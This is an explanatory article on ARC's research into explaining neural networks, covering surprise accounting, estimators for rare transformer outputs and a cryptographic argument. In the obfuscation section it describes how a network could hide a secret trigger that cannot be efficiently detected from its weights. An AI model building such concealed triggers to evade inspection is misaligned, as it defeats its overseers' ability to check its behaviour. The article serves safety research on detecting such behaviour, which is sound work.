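Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be "a huge milestone". Another commenter claimed in reply to have computed the 432-weight network's accuracy exactly. The code is private, and the reported figure matches a sampling result to all six digits. Independent samples would normally differ slightly, so the two figures may well come from the same inputs. If so, the commenter broke down observed errors rather than predicting the accuracy.

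### Counting surprises

An accurate estimate doesn't necessarily come from a full explanation. ARC's second score, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence is left unexplained. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit of surprise, and a fact with a one-in-2¹¹ chance adds 11. The total includes any surprising facts the explanation relies on, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation.

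The Alignment Research Center's count for the 10-weight network is:

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which multiple is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| The multiples are equal to one part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| The accuracy, given all of the above | About 0 bits |
| Total | About 40 bits |

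For a full explanation, this total should not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks 40 is plausible, because training probably had to make the multiples nearly equal for the network to work so well. Nobody has measured the amount of selection directly, so the comparison is a judgement.

The score penalises explanations that only list observations. Explaining a network's accuracy by checking 1,000 two-way answers one by one would add a bit to the penalty for each correct answer. Similarly, checking every region of a much deeper network could add more bits than its weights contain, which is more than training could have selected. ARC now mostly uses squared error for a given amount of computation, which is easier to work with and closer to the practical aim of estimating rare events.

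### Rare outputs in small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events in trained transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token as the most likely next token, given random text from one of eight sources, such as Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton measured the actual probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually return zero.

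Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. One, importance sampling, draws text from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If the altered distribution makes some text a million times more common, each time that text produces the target token counts as one millionth of a success. Wu and Hilton built two versions, both using gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score. The better-designed version changes one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

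The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers. The main version works like this:

1. Record the activation vector just before the output for n random texts.
2. Split each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two parts are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial vectors.
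4. Count the share of these that would produce the target token.

For example, suppose a token appears only when both parts are unusual, each with a probability of one in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 texts will contain six or seven unusual cases of each part, but probably no text with both. The 4.3 billion artificial vectors contain about 43 with both, which gives the right answer of one in 100 million. Sorting the parts makes the counting fast. But the method assumes that the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

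Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find actual text that triggers the output, and it returns zero if no search can find any. Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without an example, but it would not meet ARC's later definition of a mechanistic estimate because it estimates the distribution from samples.

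The ranking also depends on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's main score for a true probability p and an estimate q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero has no finite score. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

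They propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a new estimator that also works on activations. The estimator keeps the activation vectors closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. It then multiplies together the shares that survive each round, so if half survive every time, 30 rounds give an estimate of about one in a billion. With roughly equal penalties for high and low estimates, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tends to overestimate, which is often the better error for a safety check, and it could still do better when low estimates are penalized much more heavily.

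### The objection from cryptography

AlgZoo shows that even small networks can be hard to explain. An argument from cryptography goes further and concludes that no efficient method can predict every network from its finished weights:

1. **Small networks can compute functions that look random.** When a and b are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, and 1 − a reverses a. These two operations can be combined into any logic circuit. ARC mentions a conjecture that even fairly small circuits of a certain kind behave like random rearrangements of their inputs.
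2. **Obfuscation can hide how a program works.** Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble any program without changing what it computes. Strictly, it guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. ARC describes the effect more loosely: an observer learns nothing from the scrambled code beyond its inputs and outputs.
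3. **A network can contain a scrambled program.** This follows from the first step, since a program with a fixed running time is equivalent to a logic circuit.
4. **So reading such a network's weights is no more informative than running it.** A method that predicts every network better than that can't exist, unless the cryptographers are wrong.

For some questions, the conclusion holds even without obfuscation. Suppose a network expands a 128-bit input into 256 random-looking bits and outputs 1 only if the result equals a stored string. The network has a trigger if its designer made the string by expanding a secret input, but almost certainly has none if the designer chose the string at random. Anyone who could efficiently tell these two networks apart could also efficiently distinguish the expanded bits from random ones, which cryptographers believe is impossible for a well-chosen expansion.

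Obfuscation is a bigger problem for mechanistic estimators than for sampling. If a scrambled network outputs 1 on 90% of inputs, a hundred runs are enough to estimate that rate roughly. A mechanistic estimator can't generalise from those runs, so without advice it has no basis for an estimate near 90%.

The argument is about the worst case and doesn't imply that ordinary training produces scrambled networks. But ARC takes that case seriously because it wants estimates that remain reliable even when what a model does is hidden in its weights.

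### Watching the training

ARC's main reply is to analyze the network during training. Someone who watched the designer expand the secret input would know that the network has a trigger and what it is. Similarly, an algorithm that follows training could record each new structure as it appears in the weights. ARC thinks that extracting everything a model has learned is probably infeasible from the finished weights but likely possible from the training process. This approach doesn't help an outsider who has only the downloaded weights.

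ARC also relies on the no-coincidence principle, the belief that a very unlikely-looking pattern in a computation always has a structural reason. For example, a random rearrangement of the eight possible three-bit inputs has a one in 40,320 (8 factorial) chance of leaving them all unchanged. For the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, the chance is one in 1,024 factorial. If a circuit with ten-bit inputs does leave them all unchanged, there should be a reason, such as its second half undoing its first. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) describes a formal version of this principle as an assumption that ARC's approach might need.

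The principle is compatible with obfuscation, because the original program is an explanation of the scrambled one. But the principle guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it, so ARC also needs the training record.

ARC itself doubts whether a structured distribution is the right way to describe weights. A network might apply a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its weights, and then use the output as its real program. Suppose training tries about a million random sets of weights and keeps one for which the function's output starts with 20 zeros. The weights still look random, so "random" seems a perfect description of them, but the network's behaviour may depend on those zeros. ARC suggests that the advice should then describe the function's output instead of the weights. That fixes this example, but the advice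 would have to specify which of the network's intermediate results need describing.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but puts the chance that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network was at "less than 50-50". Christiano estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
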